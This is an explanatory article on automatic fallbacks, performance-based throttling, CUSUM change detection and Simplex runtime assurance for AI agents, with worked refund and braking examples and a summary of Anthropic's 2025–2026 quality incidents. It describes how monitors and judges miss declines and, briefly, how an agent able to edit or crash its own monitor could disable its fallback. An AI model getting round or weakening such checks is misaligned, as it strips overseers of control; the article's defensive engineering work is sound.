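# Automatic fallbacks and performance-based throttling of AI agents in live deployment

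## What fallbacks and throttles are

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out actions with little or no human approval of each one. An automatic fallback hands the agent's task to a substitute, such as an older program, another model or a person, when measurements suggest the agent is no longer fit to continue. Performance-based throttling is a milder response that keeps the agent working but gives it fewer decisions, smaller actions or narrower permissions as its performance falls. Both ideas are older than AI agents. Aircraft, industrial controllers and large computer services have relied on them for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from those fields.

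Suppose a retailer's agent decides 1,000 refund requests a day and is right 95% of the time. The rule-based system it replaced was right 92% of the time. The older system is the baseline, a method of known performance against which the firm judges the agent. On an ordinary day the agent makes about 50 mistakes, compared with about 80 for the rules. The agent's accuracy could then fall, perhaps because a courier changes the format of its delivery records or fraudsters learn which stories lead to a payment. At 92% the agent is no better than the rules, and at 85% it makes 150 mistakes a day, 70 more than the rules would have made. What should happen if the people responsible won't look at the figures until next week?

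Going back to the rules may be the right response, but it assumes that the firm can detect the fall in accuracy and that the rules still work as well as they did. It also leaves open how the firm would return the work to the agent.

### The parts of a scheme

A complete scheme has four parts, which act in this order: measurement, trigger, response and restoration.

Measuring the agent's performance is hard because refund decisions aren't labelled right or wrong. The firm can have staff decide a random sample of requests again each day, which gives an unbiased estimate but takes staff time. Counting successful appeals is easier but gives a biased estimate, since customers appeal against wrongful refusals and don't report wrongful payments. The trigger is the measured condition that sets off the response, for example an audited accuracy below 92% over three days. A more sensitive trigger shortens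 the detection delay, which is the time or number of decisions between the fall in performance and the trigger, but it produces more false alarms, in which it fires although the agent is performing as it should. The response is a fallback or a throttle, and restoration gives authority back to the agent.

The response can escalate in stages. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) is a conceptual paper from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organisations and logistics. It describes a loop of signal, trigger and action in which the action becomes more restrictive as the trouble grows. When a signal crosses a hard threshold, the system narrows the set of actions open to the agent. If the breach persists, a conservative policy takes over. If the high-risk state lasts, the agent needs a person's authorisation before it commits to any action. The signals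 include the remaining distance to a safety limit, the rate of near misses and the number of times the agent's choices run up against a constraint. The system logs every step with the state, trigger, action and reason.

Their worked example, which illustrates the design but does not test it, is a factory that supplies a distribution centre. The monitor watches for late deliveries, production that keeps hitting the plant's capacity, and orders that vary more than customer demand. If a breach occurs, a base-stock policy, an old and simple rule that reorders up to a fixed level, takes over ordering. If the breach persists, the system brings in a person, and a table drawn up beforehand specifies who has the authority.

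Software engineers use a more compact version of the full cycle, called a circuit breaker. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes it as having three states. In the closed state, requests flow normally while a counter records recent failures. If too many failures occur within a set period, the breaker moves to the open state, in which requests fail at once or receive a stored default answer. When a timer runs out, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a few trial requests through. It closes again after a run of successes, but a single failure reopens it and restarts the timer.

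AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, suggests sample settings for such a breaker in AI agents. The breaker trips when half of all calls within 60 seconds return errors, or after five time-outs in a row, and it attempts recovery every 30 seconds. These settings catch a tool or model that has stopped responding. They would miss the refund agent's decline, because a wrong refund decision arrives promptly and without an error code. The firm can use the same cycle, but it has to supply its own measurement of the agent's performance.

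### Why the way back has a different threshold

Suppose the retailer removes the agent when its measured accuracy drops below 92% and reinstates it when accuracy rises back above that threshold. If the agent's true accuracy is near 92%, its measured accuracy will cross the threshold repeatedly because of chance variation in the daily sample. Each time, staff come in or go home, half-finished cases change hands, and two customers with the same complaint get different answers on consecutive days.

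Designers usually prevent rapid switching by setting the thresholds apart, so that the agent leaves at 92% but returns only at, say, 94%. This gap is called hysteresis. They can also set a minimum dwell time, a period that must pass before another switch. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) presents both, and their combination, as common ways to stop rapid switching between controllers. The Simplex architecture, used in physical systems, pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a verified backup. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) point out that switching too quickly between two controllers can make a machine unstable even when each controller is stable alone, so they require a dwell time before control goes back.

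A system can also be too cautious about leaving the backup. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) allows a return only when another switch to the backup looks unlikely for several time steps. It notes that a stricter condition guaranteeing no such switch might leave the backup in control longer than desired. In the refund case, each unnecessary day on the rules means about 30 fewer correct decisions.

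It is also hard to know when to restore the agent, because once the rules decide every request, the agent produces no new decisions to measure. A timer can expire without anything having improved. The half-open state solves this by testing the agent on live requests. The retailer could instead let the agent decide each request in parallel, without using its decisions, and compare its answers with audited ones. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts through machines, says that a return to normal operation should require evidence that the cause of the trouble has gone, and either method would meet that condition.

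### Four kinds of fallback

A fallback can hand control to a simpler controller, another model or a person, or it can stop the agent. Each option relies on an assumption that may fail when the fallback is needed.

A firm that falls back on a simpler controller, such as the refund rules, assumes that the controller's past record still holds. The 92% comes from a time when staff maintained the rules and requests had a certain mix. If the returns policy has changed since and nobody has updated the rules, the true figure may be much lower. The firm also assumes that the fault lies in the agent. If the fault is instead in the courier's records, which the rules also rely on, one event disables both the agent and its fallback, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

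When a model has an outage, another model can easily replace it. AWS recommends a chain of alternative models for this case, with a notice to users whenever quality drops. Switching models is a less convincing fix for bad judgment, because the substitute has to make its mistakes on different cases. Dai and colleagues, writing about hospitals, call having one AI check another a weak safeguard, because the second often has the same data and blind spots. Their objection applies equally to having one AI take over from another.

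A person may bring knowledge that neither program has, but this fallback assumes that somebody is available, understands the situation and has time. If a clerk needs three minutes per refund request, 1,000 requests a day take 50 hours of work. That would occupy more than six full-time clerks, whom the firm presumably stopped employing when it automated the task. With physical machines, a person may have only seconds to take over. *Physical AI* (2026), a different survey from the one of the same title above, says that the handover delay must be bounded, and that a robot needs a safe way to wait if the delay exceeds its remaining safety margin.

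A stop relies on the system having a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm. The retailer can leave requests in a queue, which is nearly harmless for an afternoon but much less so after a month.

Designers often put several fallbacks in order. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes that a robot first perform a braking manoeuvre verified in advance, then try backing up to an earlier safe position, then plan again, and finally call a human operator. When a tool fails, AWS's sequence is to try an equivalent tool, then reduce the service, and finally involve a person. The robot sequence probably starts with braking because a moving robot can do damage while the software looks for alternatives.

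Sources define "fallback" differently. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026), which evaluates how agents cope with mounting difficulties, counts a response as fallback only if the agent itself can still advance the task, so calling a person does not qualify. The international vocabulary for automated driving, reproduced in FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), includes both a person taking the wheel and a vehicle bringing itself to a stop, although the automated system doesn't finish the trip in either case. The broader definition makes it possible to compare all four responses, including those that abandon the task.

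### Tasks that can stop and tasks that must continue

Road vehicles fall between the refund queue and an aircraft, because they can stop but where and how they stop matters. The fallback state in automated driving is called a minimal risk condition. BSI, the British standards body, defines it in *Minimal risk condition* as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip cannot continue. A car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might pull onto the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might halt at once. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Proposed guidance on such systems, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*,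 lists stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot as possible end states, but prescribes none of them.

Stopping some robots is itself dangerous. A legged robot frozen in mid-stride may fall. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds the examples of robots that are supporting a person or holding a dangerous object, where the least risky option may be to retreat slowly or to set the object down first.

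An aircraft about to land has no safe state it can reach immediately, so its fallback has to keep it flying. The European rules for automatic landing in very poor visibility, EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) and the paragraphs that follow it, distinguish two designs. A fail-passive system may lose the ability to land automatically, but below the height at which the crew must decide whether to land, this may happen in no more than one in a thousand approaches. The system must detect and neutralise all but the very rarest faults before they noticeably disturb the flight path, so that the pilot takes over an aeroplane in good order and can land it or climb away. A fail-operational system must keep working after a first failure, and then becomes fail-passive. The rules require total loss of the system close to the ground to be "extremely remote". They also require special precautions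 against redundant parts disengaging together, which is another example of the common-cause problem.

When an agent that pays suppliers or schedules hospital beds stops, harm begins almost at once. In this respect it is closer to a system landing an aircraft than to one handling a refund queue, though few business tasks leave as little room for error as a landing.

### What a throttle can reduce

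An agent's authority has several dimensions, and a throttle can shrink any of them separately.

| What shrinks | The refund agent | A delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | Decides 200 requests a day; the rules decide 800 | Drives one trip in five under the learned controller |
| Size of action | Pays refunds of up to $50 only | Moves at half speed |
| Permissions | Recommends a refund but cannot issue it | Loses a skill that depends on a doubtful sensor |
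| Confidence weight | Contributes a quarter of the refund amount | Contributes a quarter of the steering command |
| Operating domain | Handles domestic orders only | Keeps to wide pavements in daylight |

Reducing permissions is perhaps the most natural throttle for software agents. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a proposed governance framework, would move an agent that behaves abnormally into a read-only or search-only mode, where it could still summarise documents but not change anything. A firm can also throttle an agent by increasing supervision. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision distinct from capability and describes five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Moving staff from observer to approver reduces the agent's autonomy without changing its model or tools.

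The confidence weight needs more explanation. It is a number *w* between 0 and 1 that mixes the two sources of action:

action = *w* × (agent's action) + (1 − *w*) × (baseline's action)

If the agent's proposed refund is $80, the rule-based refund is $40 and *w* is 0.25, the customer receives $50. Mixing gives smoother behaviour than a sudden switch, which matters for motors and steering. But Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) warn in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that two conflicting commands can cancel out, and that a mixture is hard to prove safe. If one controller would steer left around a post and the other right, the average drives straight into it. Averaging also doesn't make sense for a yes-or-no decision.

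A throttle gives less protection than an all-or-nothing switch, but it keeps some of the agent's benefit and some information about its performance. Suppose the refund agent's accuracy falls to 90%. At full authority it makes 100 mistakes a day, and the rules would make 80. If the firm leaves it a random fifth of the cases, the total is 84 (20 from the agent and 64 from the rules). Those four extra mistakes seem worth accepting for 200 decisions a day from which to judge whether the agent has recovered. But if the agent's accuracy has collapsed to 50%, the same throttle gives 164 mistakes a day, compared with 80 if the firm switched the agent off. Some schemes tie the agent's authority to a performance budget, which is a running surplus over a required fraction of the baseline's results. An agent with a poor record therefore has little budget left to risk.

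A throttle is also a partial fallback, because a person or another system has to decide the 800 requests that the agent no longer handles. All the assumptions described above apply to that replacement.

In ordinary computing, throttling depends on load, not on how well the work is done. Microsoft's *Throttling pattern* limits how much of a shared service each customer can use, so that heavy traffic does not exhaust its capacity. In its example, two customers who send 5 and 10 requests a second get through, and a third who sends 150 gets an error message. Such a limit would not stop a refund agent that got every decision wrong at a modest pace, but it might stop a flawless one during the busy week after Christmas.

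### What kinds of evidence exist

A mathematical proof can cover every situation that its model includes, even ones that nobody has thought to test. But a proof that the backup can always recover holds only if the real machine has the friction, delays and sensor errors that the model assumes. Jäger and colleagues therefore take their controller from simulated equations to a more realistic simulator and then to a physical robot. Such experiments can make a fair comparison by running the same fault with and without the fallback, but only for the faults that the experimenters chose to inject. Studies of people can measure how quickly and how well someone takes over, but volunteers who expect an alarm within the hour are in a different position from operators who have waited months for one.

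Records from deployed systems show how often fallbacks fire under real conditions, but they are hard to interpret. When a fallback fires and nothing bad follows, it may have prevented harm or been a false alarm, and usually nobody knows what the agent would have done otherwise. A robot can also have a low collision rate but be useless because it stops constantly, so *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* recommends that developers report how often fallbacks fire alongside the collision rate.

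Regulators tend to combine sources of evidence. For fail-operational landing systems, EASA asks for analysis, supported where necessary by simulation and flight tests, and accepts data from aircraft in service as supplementary evidence of reliability. The proposed UN technical regulation for automated driving, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires virtual, track and road tests, a documented safety case and monitoring after the vehicles go on sale. Incident reports add actual chains of events that ended badly, which the other sources may not contain. One report can show that a failure is possible, but incident reports don't give a failure rate because people rarely write up cases where the fallback worked.

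## How quickly a fall in performance can be detected

Some triggers use a physical quantity that a sensor can measure directly, such as a robot's distance from an obstacle. The refund agent's error rate, by contrast, can only be estimated over many decisions, and a run of bad luck looks much like the start of a real decline. A trigger based on the error rate therefore can't respond reliably until enough decisions have been observed. Statisticians have worked out how long this must take under ideal conditions.

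### Why a recent average makes a poor trigger

Suppose for now that the retailer learns at once whether each decision was right. It could check the agent's accuracy over each batch of 100 requests and switch to the rules whenever accuracy falls below 92%. An agent that is still 95% accurate makes five mistakes in a typical batch, but by chance it makes nine or more in about 6% of batches. With ten batches a day, the retailer would have a false alarm every day or two.

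Averaging over the last 1,000 requests makes such accidents very rare, but old decisions then dilute the new ones. If the error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the average passes 8% only after about 600 new requests. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 50%, the average still takes about 67 requests to pass 8%, although anyone reading the decisions one by one would notice much sooner. Larger falls call for shorter windows, but the firm doesn't know in advance how large a fall will be.

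*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes a similar weakness in the Shewhart chart, a tool from factory quality control. The chart compares only the latest observation or batch with a limit, and ignoring earlier data matters most when the change is small.

### The cumulative sum test

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a test that uses past results without fixing a window. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a score that rises with each mistake and falls with each correct decision. The firm chooses two error rates, the normal one (5%) and a bad one that it wants to detect (say 10%). It starts the score at zero and updates it after every request:

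new score = max(0, previous score + ℓ)

Here ℓ is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the observed outcome's probability at the bad error rate to its probability at the normal rate. A mistake is twice as likely at 10% as at 5%, so it adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693. A correct decision is slightly less likely at the bad rate, so it adds ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054. It takes about 13 correct decisions to cancel one mistake. The floor at zero stops a long run of correct decisions from pushing the total below zero and delaying a later alarm.

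While the agent's true error rate is 5%, the score tends to fall, by 0.017 per request on average, and stays near zero. At 10% it gains 0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054, or about 0.0207, per request. Statisticians call this average gain the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can tell the two rates apart. The alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold. For a tolerance of one false alarm per 10,000 requests, Xie and colleagues give the threshold as ln(10,000) = 9.21. The expected delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average gain:

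ln(10,000) / 0.0207 ≈ 450 requests

Among 450 requests at the higher error rate, 45 mistakes add 31.2 and 405 correct decisions subtract 21.9, which leaves 9.3.

If the firm wants to detect a rise to 50% instead, a mistake adds ln(0.50/0.05) = 2.303, a correct decision subtracts 0.642, and the average gain is 0.830. Detection then takes 9.21/0.830, or about 11 requests, whereas the test set for 10% would take about 29 to detect the same rise. But if the error rate rises only to 10%, the score in the 50% test tends to fall, so only a chance cluster of mistakes would set off the alarm. A firm can run both tests at once if it accepts a few more false alarms.

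These delays are approximations that become accurate only as the tolerated false-alarm rate approaches zero. The threshold is also higher than necessary. It guarantees an average of at least 10,000 requests between false alarms, but in the 10% example the actual average would be several hundred thousand. A firm that used simulation to set a lower threshold could detect the doubling in roughly half the time.

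Page arrived at the test by intuition, and Lorden later proved in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971) that it is close to optimal. Lorden compared all detection rules that meet a given limit on false alarms, judging each by its worst-case average delay over all possible times of the change and all possible histories before it. As the limit becomes stricter, the ratio of CUSUM's worst-case delay to the smallest achievable one approaches 1. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes this as the first optimality result for the problem. Moustakides proved a stronger result in 1986, that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal however strict the limit. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) restates this theorem. The proofs assume that outcomes are independent, that they arrive immediately, and that the firm knows both error rates.

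Someone still has to choose the threshold. Dai and colleagues treat this choice as a trade-off among missed detections, false alarms, delay and the workload of human reviewers. In the refund example, a false alarm that switches the system to the rules for a day means about 30 more mistakes. If false alarms actually came once per 10,000 requests, or every ten days, they would cause about 1,100 mistakes a year. Because the threshold grows with the logarithm of the tolerated gap between false alarms, making them a tenth as frequent would lengthen the detection delay by only about 110 requests, adding about six mistakes to each real decline. The firm should therefore prefer the higher threshold unless declines are very frequent.

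### Late outcomes and small audits

In practice the retailer may wait weeks to learn that it has paid a fraudster, and a better test cannot shorten that wait. If outcomes arrive after three weeks, the agent makes another 21,000 decisions before the first informative outcome comes in, and a doubled error rate produces 1,050 extra mistakes. In the ideal case, with a detection delay of 450 requests, there were about 22.

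An audit provides outcomes sooner, but for fewer requests. If each check takes three minutes, staff can check 50 random requests a day in two and a half hours. They would then need nine days to check 450, or half as long if they checked 100 a day. The agent makes about 450 extra mistakes in those nine days.

### Changes in the mix of cases

The error rate can also rise when the agent has not got worse. Suppose the agent gets 3% of simple requests and 15% of complicated ones wrong, and a sixth of all requests are complicated. Its overall error rate is 5%. If the share of complicated requests rises to half, the overall rate becomes 9% and the alarm will probably go off. Switching to the rules would make things worse if they handle complicated requests worse than the agent does.

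Large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems that many current agents run on, are especially exposed to such shifts. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists changes in users, document collections, model versions and attempts at abuse as possible causes. Users also adapt to earlier answers, so outcomes aren't independent and the simple formula doesn't strictly apply.

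An operator could keep updating the error rate it treats as normal, using recent results. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) explain that a fixed baseline raises false alarms as conditions drift, while an adaptive one can come to treat a slow decline as normal. They conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off.

Giving the same requests to the agent and the baseline makes a fall in performance easier to detect. McNemar's test compares the two using only the requests that exactly one of them gets right, since the others don't show which is better. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) used this test to check whether cheaper-to-run versions of language models had lost accuracy. With about 20,000 benchmark questions, the test detected a fall of 0.3 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level.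 Treating the two models' scores as independent would typically have overstated the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

Their results are also evidence against fixed tolerances. Rerunning an unchanged model altered whether 1.3% of its answers were right, with almost no effect on overall accuracy. A rule that ignored falls of up to two points would have passed a version with a clear loss of 0.8 points. Benchmark questions come with correct answers but live refunds don't, so the retailer would still need its auditors to use the method on refunds.

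### Proxy measures

Because true outcomes arrive slowly and audits are expensive, operators often measure proxies such as the agent's stated confidence, the agreement among its repeated answers, or a grade from another model. Xie distinguishes confidence, which comes from the model, from validity, which depends on whether the stated uncertainty proves accurate in use, so an agent can be very confident but badly calibrated.

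*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested several such signals in conversations of 100 turns. Three models kept track of budgets, stocks and schedules while an exact solver supplied the right answer at every turn. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within roughly twenty turns. For GPT-4o-mini, the only model with complete data on repeated answers, the similarity of those answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and logical coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. The signals missed the drop in accuracy because a model can reason consistently from a wrong stock figure. These models are well behind the current frontier, so the size of the drop may not carry over to newer ones, but the reason the signals failed seems more general.

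A second model's grade carries information about correctness. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested one such judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 labelled prompts. It flagged 55% of failures and 5% of sound runs. If a judge of that quality graded every refund decision, a doubling of the true error rate would raise the share of flagged decisions from 7.7% to 10.2%. CUSUM would need about 2,300 requests, or a little over two days, to detect this increase, compared with 450 requests for perfect grades. Using the judge would still be faster than a perfect audit of 50 requests a day.

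The judge's detection rate varied widely around this average. It caught every case in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which corrupted material had entered the agent's context. Suppose a courier's new record format caused all the extra refund mistakes, and the judge flagged only 18% of them. The flagged share would rise from 7.7% to 8.3%, and detection would take about 33,000 requests, or more than a month.

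The judge may also change. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a monitor for commercial search and recommendation systems, warns that a provider can replace the model behind a judge without notice. Changing the prompt or answer format moved one judge's AUC by about 0.04. AUC measures how well a judge's scores separate good results from bad, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The monitor therefore records the judge's identity with each run, so engineers can check whether the judge changed when the scores did.

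Dubey also built monitors that need no judge and tested them in a study of 2,823 agent runs. They apply CUSUM to signals that software can record easily, such as the wording of each step, tool errors and response times, and they learn what is normal from successful runs. Normal behaviour was specific to each deployment, and a monitor calibrated on one model raised false alarms on 75% of sound runs when moved to another. In a direct comparison, the monitor caught 54% of failures, with false alarms on 17% of sound runs. A simple program that recalculated the agent's stated total from the data it had received caught 60%, with no false alarms in 63 sound runs. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised the share of failures caught to 96%. The retailer could recompute the amount due on each order in the same way, but this would not show whether the customer is telling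 the truth.

*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested a monitor with a preset limit on false alarms, using a small language model that answered multiple-choice questions. Every harmful change in the test set off the alarm within 5,000 queries, and no harmless change did. When a smaller model replaced the original, the miss rate rose to 16.4% with the old calibration, above the 10% target. With recalibration, it was 9.9%.

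### Agents with few decisions

The refund agent makes 450 decisions in half a day. An agent that vets five supplier contracts a week would need about 90 weeks to make that many, and by then the model and the contracts would probably both have changed.

Şenol derives the smallest fall that a single check of *n* independent outcomes can reliably detect. If the check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and must catch the fall 80% of the time, the formula is:

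smallest detectable fall = (1.645 × σ₀ + 0.842 × σ₁) / √*n*

Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single outcome before and after the change. For an agent that is normally 80% accurate, the smallest fall that 20 outcomes can reveal is about 24 percentage points. Pooling six such agents lowers this to 10 points, and pooling 18 lowers it to 5. Repeated checks increase the smallest detectable fall, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. Dividing the 5% false-alarm allowance over 67 checks raises the 24 points to 38. In simulations of the detectors that Şenol used, a single conversation of 100 turns gave an 80% chance of detection only when accuracy fell by about 50 points.

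A firm can detect a fall in performance sooner by pooling results from agents that run the same model on similar work. If it has only one such agent, a performance trigger will miss most declines less severe than a collapse, and a fixed cap on the value of each contract probably offers better protection.

### Slow detection at Anthropic

A high volume of work doesn't guarantee quick detection. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, by Anthropic, traces a spell of poor answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025 to three faults in the company's computer systems. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, gives a similar account of three changes to its programming agent and related products. The intervals below include diagnosis and repair as well as detection.

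| Fault or change | Start | First fix or withdrawal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Faulty selection of the next word | 26 August 2025 | 4 or 12 September, depending on the model | 9 or 17 |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
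| Instruction to write briefly | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The server fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Users had begun to complain in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, dates the end of the incident to 17 September.

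A fault that affects a small share of requests can be hard to detect in an overall average. Anthropic published no error rates, so this example assumes that 5% of ordinary answers and 50% of misrouted ones were bad. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate would rise from 5% to only 5.36%, and detecting the rise with CUSUM would take about 69,000 graded answers. With 16% misrouted, it would take about 230. Scoring the faulty group of servers separately would have taken about 11, although running many separate scores increases the number of false alarms. A company with millions of users can collect 69,000 answers quickly, but it also has to grade them. Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems and make them more sensitive.

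The 2026 problems still got past Anthropic's checks. Anthropic had deliberately lowered the reasoning effort, giving up some quality for speed, and reversed the change after users objected. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Weeks of internal testing had shown no visible loss from the instruction to write briefly. One evaluation showed a 3% drop only after engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the instructions one at a time. In both years, user complaints prompted the investigation, and a fallback tied to the evaluations Anthropic was already running would probably not have been triggered.

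## Proofs about switching to a backup controller

A trigger based on the agent's error rate has to wait until the agent has made enough mistakes to set it off. If the agent controls a machine, and engineers can calculate how the machine will move, they may not need to wait. A method called runtime assurance checks each action before it takes effect, and hands control to a backup if the action might lead to a situation from which the backup couldn't recover. The method comes with a mathematical proof that the machine stays safe whatever the agent does, provided that several assumptions hold.

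### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation Sha supervised, summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any, and then run a simple check that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the final answer is correct however bad the fast program is.

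Engineers often can't tell whether a single steering command is correct, so Sha judges the command by the state it leads to. In a Simplex system, a verified decision module therefore chooses at each step between the unverified controller (here, the AI agent) and its simpler, verified backup. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has complex normal flight software and secondary software that uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the older laws can handle.

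The decision module can't simply check that nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no braking can save it. The module therefore needs to know the recoverable region, the set of situations from which the backup can still keep the system safe. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define this as the largest set of states *R* with two properties:

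- *R* contains no unsafe state.
- If the system is in *R* and the backup acts, the next state is also in *R*.

The switching condition follows from the definition. At each check, the module predicts the state that the agent's proposed action would produce. If that state is in *R*, the agent acts; otherwise, the backup does.

The proof that this is safe is by induction. Suppose the system starts in *R*. If the agent acts, the module has already checked that the next state is in *R*. If the backup acts, the next state is in *R* by definition. The system is therefore in *R* at every check and is never unsafe. Real machines also move between checks, so *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) gives a fuller test. Every state the machine could reach before the next check must be safe, and every state it could be in at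 that check must be recoverable.

The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, verification doesn't get harder as the agent becomes more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they change the agent. But the guarantee covers only the safety rule. A delivery robot that drove in circles around an empty car park would never cause a switch to the backup controller, so its operator would still need a trigger based on performance.

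### A braking example

Suppose an agent drives a vehicle at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The decision module checks the vehicle every 0.5 seconds, the backup brakes at 5 m/s², and the agent cannot speed up between checks. A vehicle travelling at speed *v* and braking at rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, which here is 40 m. If the module leaves the agent in control, the vehicle may cover another 10 m before the next check. The agent can therefore keep control only if the gap is at least:

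20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 m

If the gap to the obstacle is 58 m at one check, the agent keeps control. Half a second later the gap may be 48 m. Waiting for another check could leave only 38 m, which is less than the 40 m the backup needs to stop the vehicle, so the backup takes over at once and stops it 8 m short of the obstacle.

More frequent checks would let the agent keep control at smaller gaps, down to 42 m with ten checks a second. If the agent could accelerate at 2 m/s², the vehicle could travel 10.25 m and reach 21 m/s between checks half a second apart, and the required gap would rise to about 54 m.

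### How the assumptions can fail

In the tightest case the rule allows, the gap is exactly 50 m at one check and 40 m at the next, when the backup takes over. The vehicle then stops just as it reaches the obstacle. The table shows what happens in this case if one assumption is false.

| Assumption | Example of failure | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| The model is correct | A wet road limits braking to 4 m/s² | 9 m/s |
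| The sensors are correct | The sensor overstates the gap by 5 m | 7 m/s |
| The check is on time | The module misses one check | 10 m/s |
| The backup works | The brakes have failed | 20 m/s |

Engineers can protect against an uncertain model by planning for the worst case. If braking might be as weak as 3 m/s², the required gap rises to about 77 m, and on a dry road the backup controller takes over from the agent much earlier than necessary. Engineers also have to know which uncertainties to include. Jäger and colleagues found that predicting one step ahead kept a simulated robot within its limit when the simulation matched their equations, but not in a more realistic simulator or on the physical robot.

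Phan and colleagues use a definition of the recoverable region that assumes the backup can observe the system's full state. If it can't, engineers may be able to reconstruct the state from past observations, but Phan and colleagues warn that this is error-prone. A vehicle might calculate its braking distance correctly but still hit a pedestrian because its sensors couldn't see them behind a parked van.

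Sha also requires that faults in the agent not corrupt the decision module or the backup. If all three share a computer, an agent that crashes that computer disables its own fallback. The same danger arises if an office agent has permission to edit the program that monitors it.

### Variants of Simplex

Proving that a backup always works can be very hard, especially if the backup is itself a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with checks while the machine runs. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, machines under computer control.) At each step, the unverified backup proposes a plan that begins with the agent's next command and ends in a state where the machine can remain safely. The decision module simulates the plan and stores it if it is safe. If a later plan fails the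 check, or the calculation takes too long, the machine continues with the stored plan.

In the braking example, the plan is to follow the agent for half a second and then brake to a stop. At a gap of 58 m, the plan needs 50 m, so the module accepts it. At 48 m, a new plan would again need 50 m, so the module rejects it and carries out the rest of the old one, which is to brake. The safety proof again uses induction, since the module only replaces one safe plan with another. A module that rejected every plan would be safe but useless, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the agent always keeps control if its commands are recoverable, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan. The design still needs an accurate model and a safe plan to start from.

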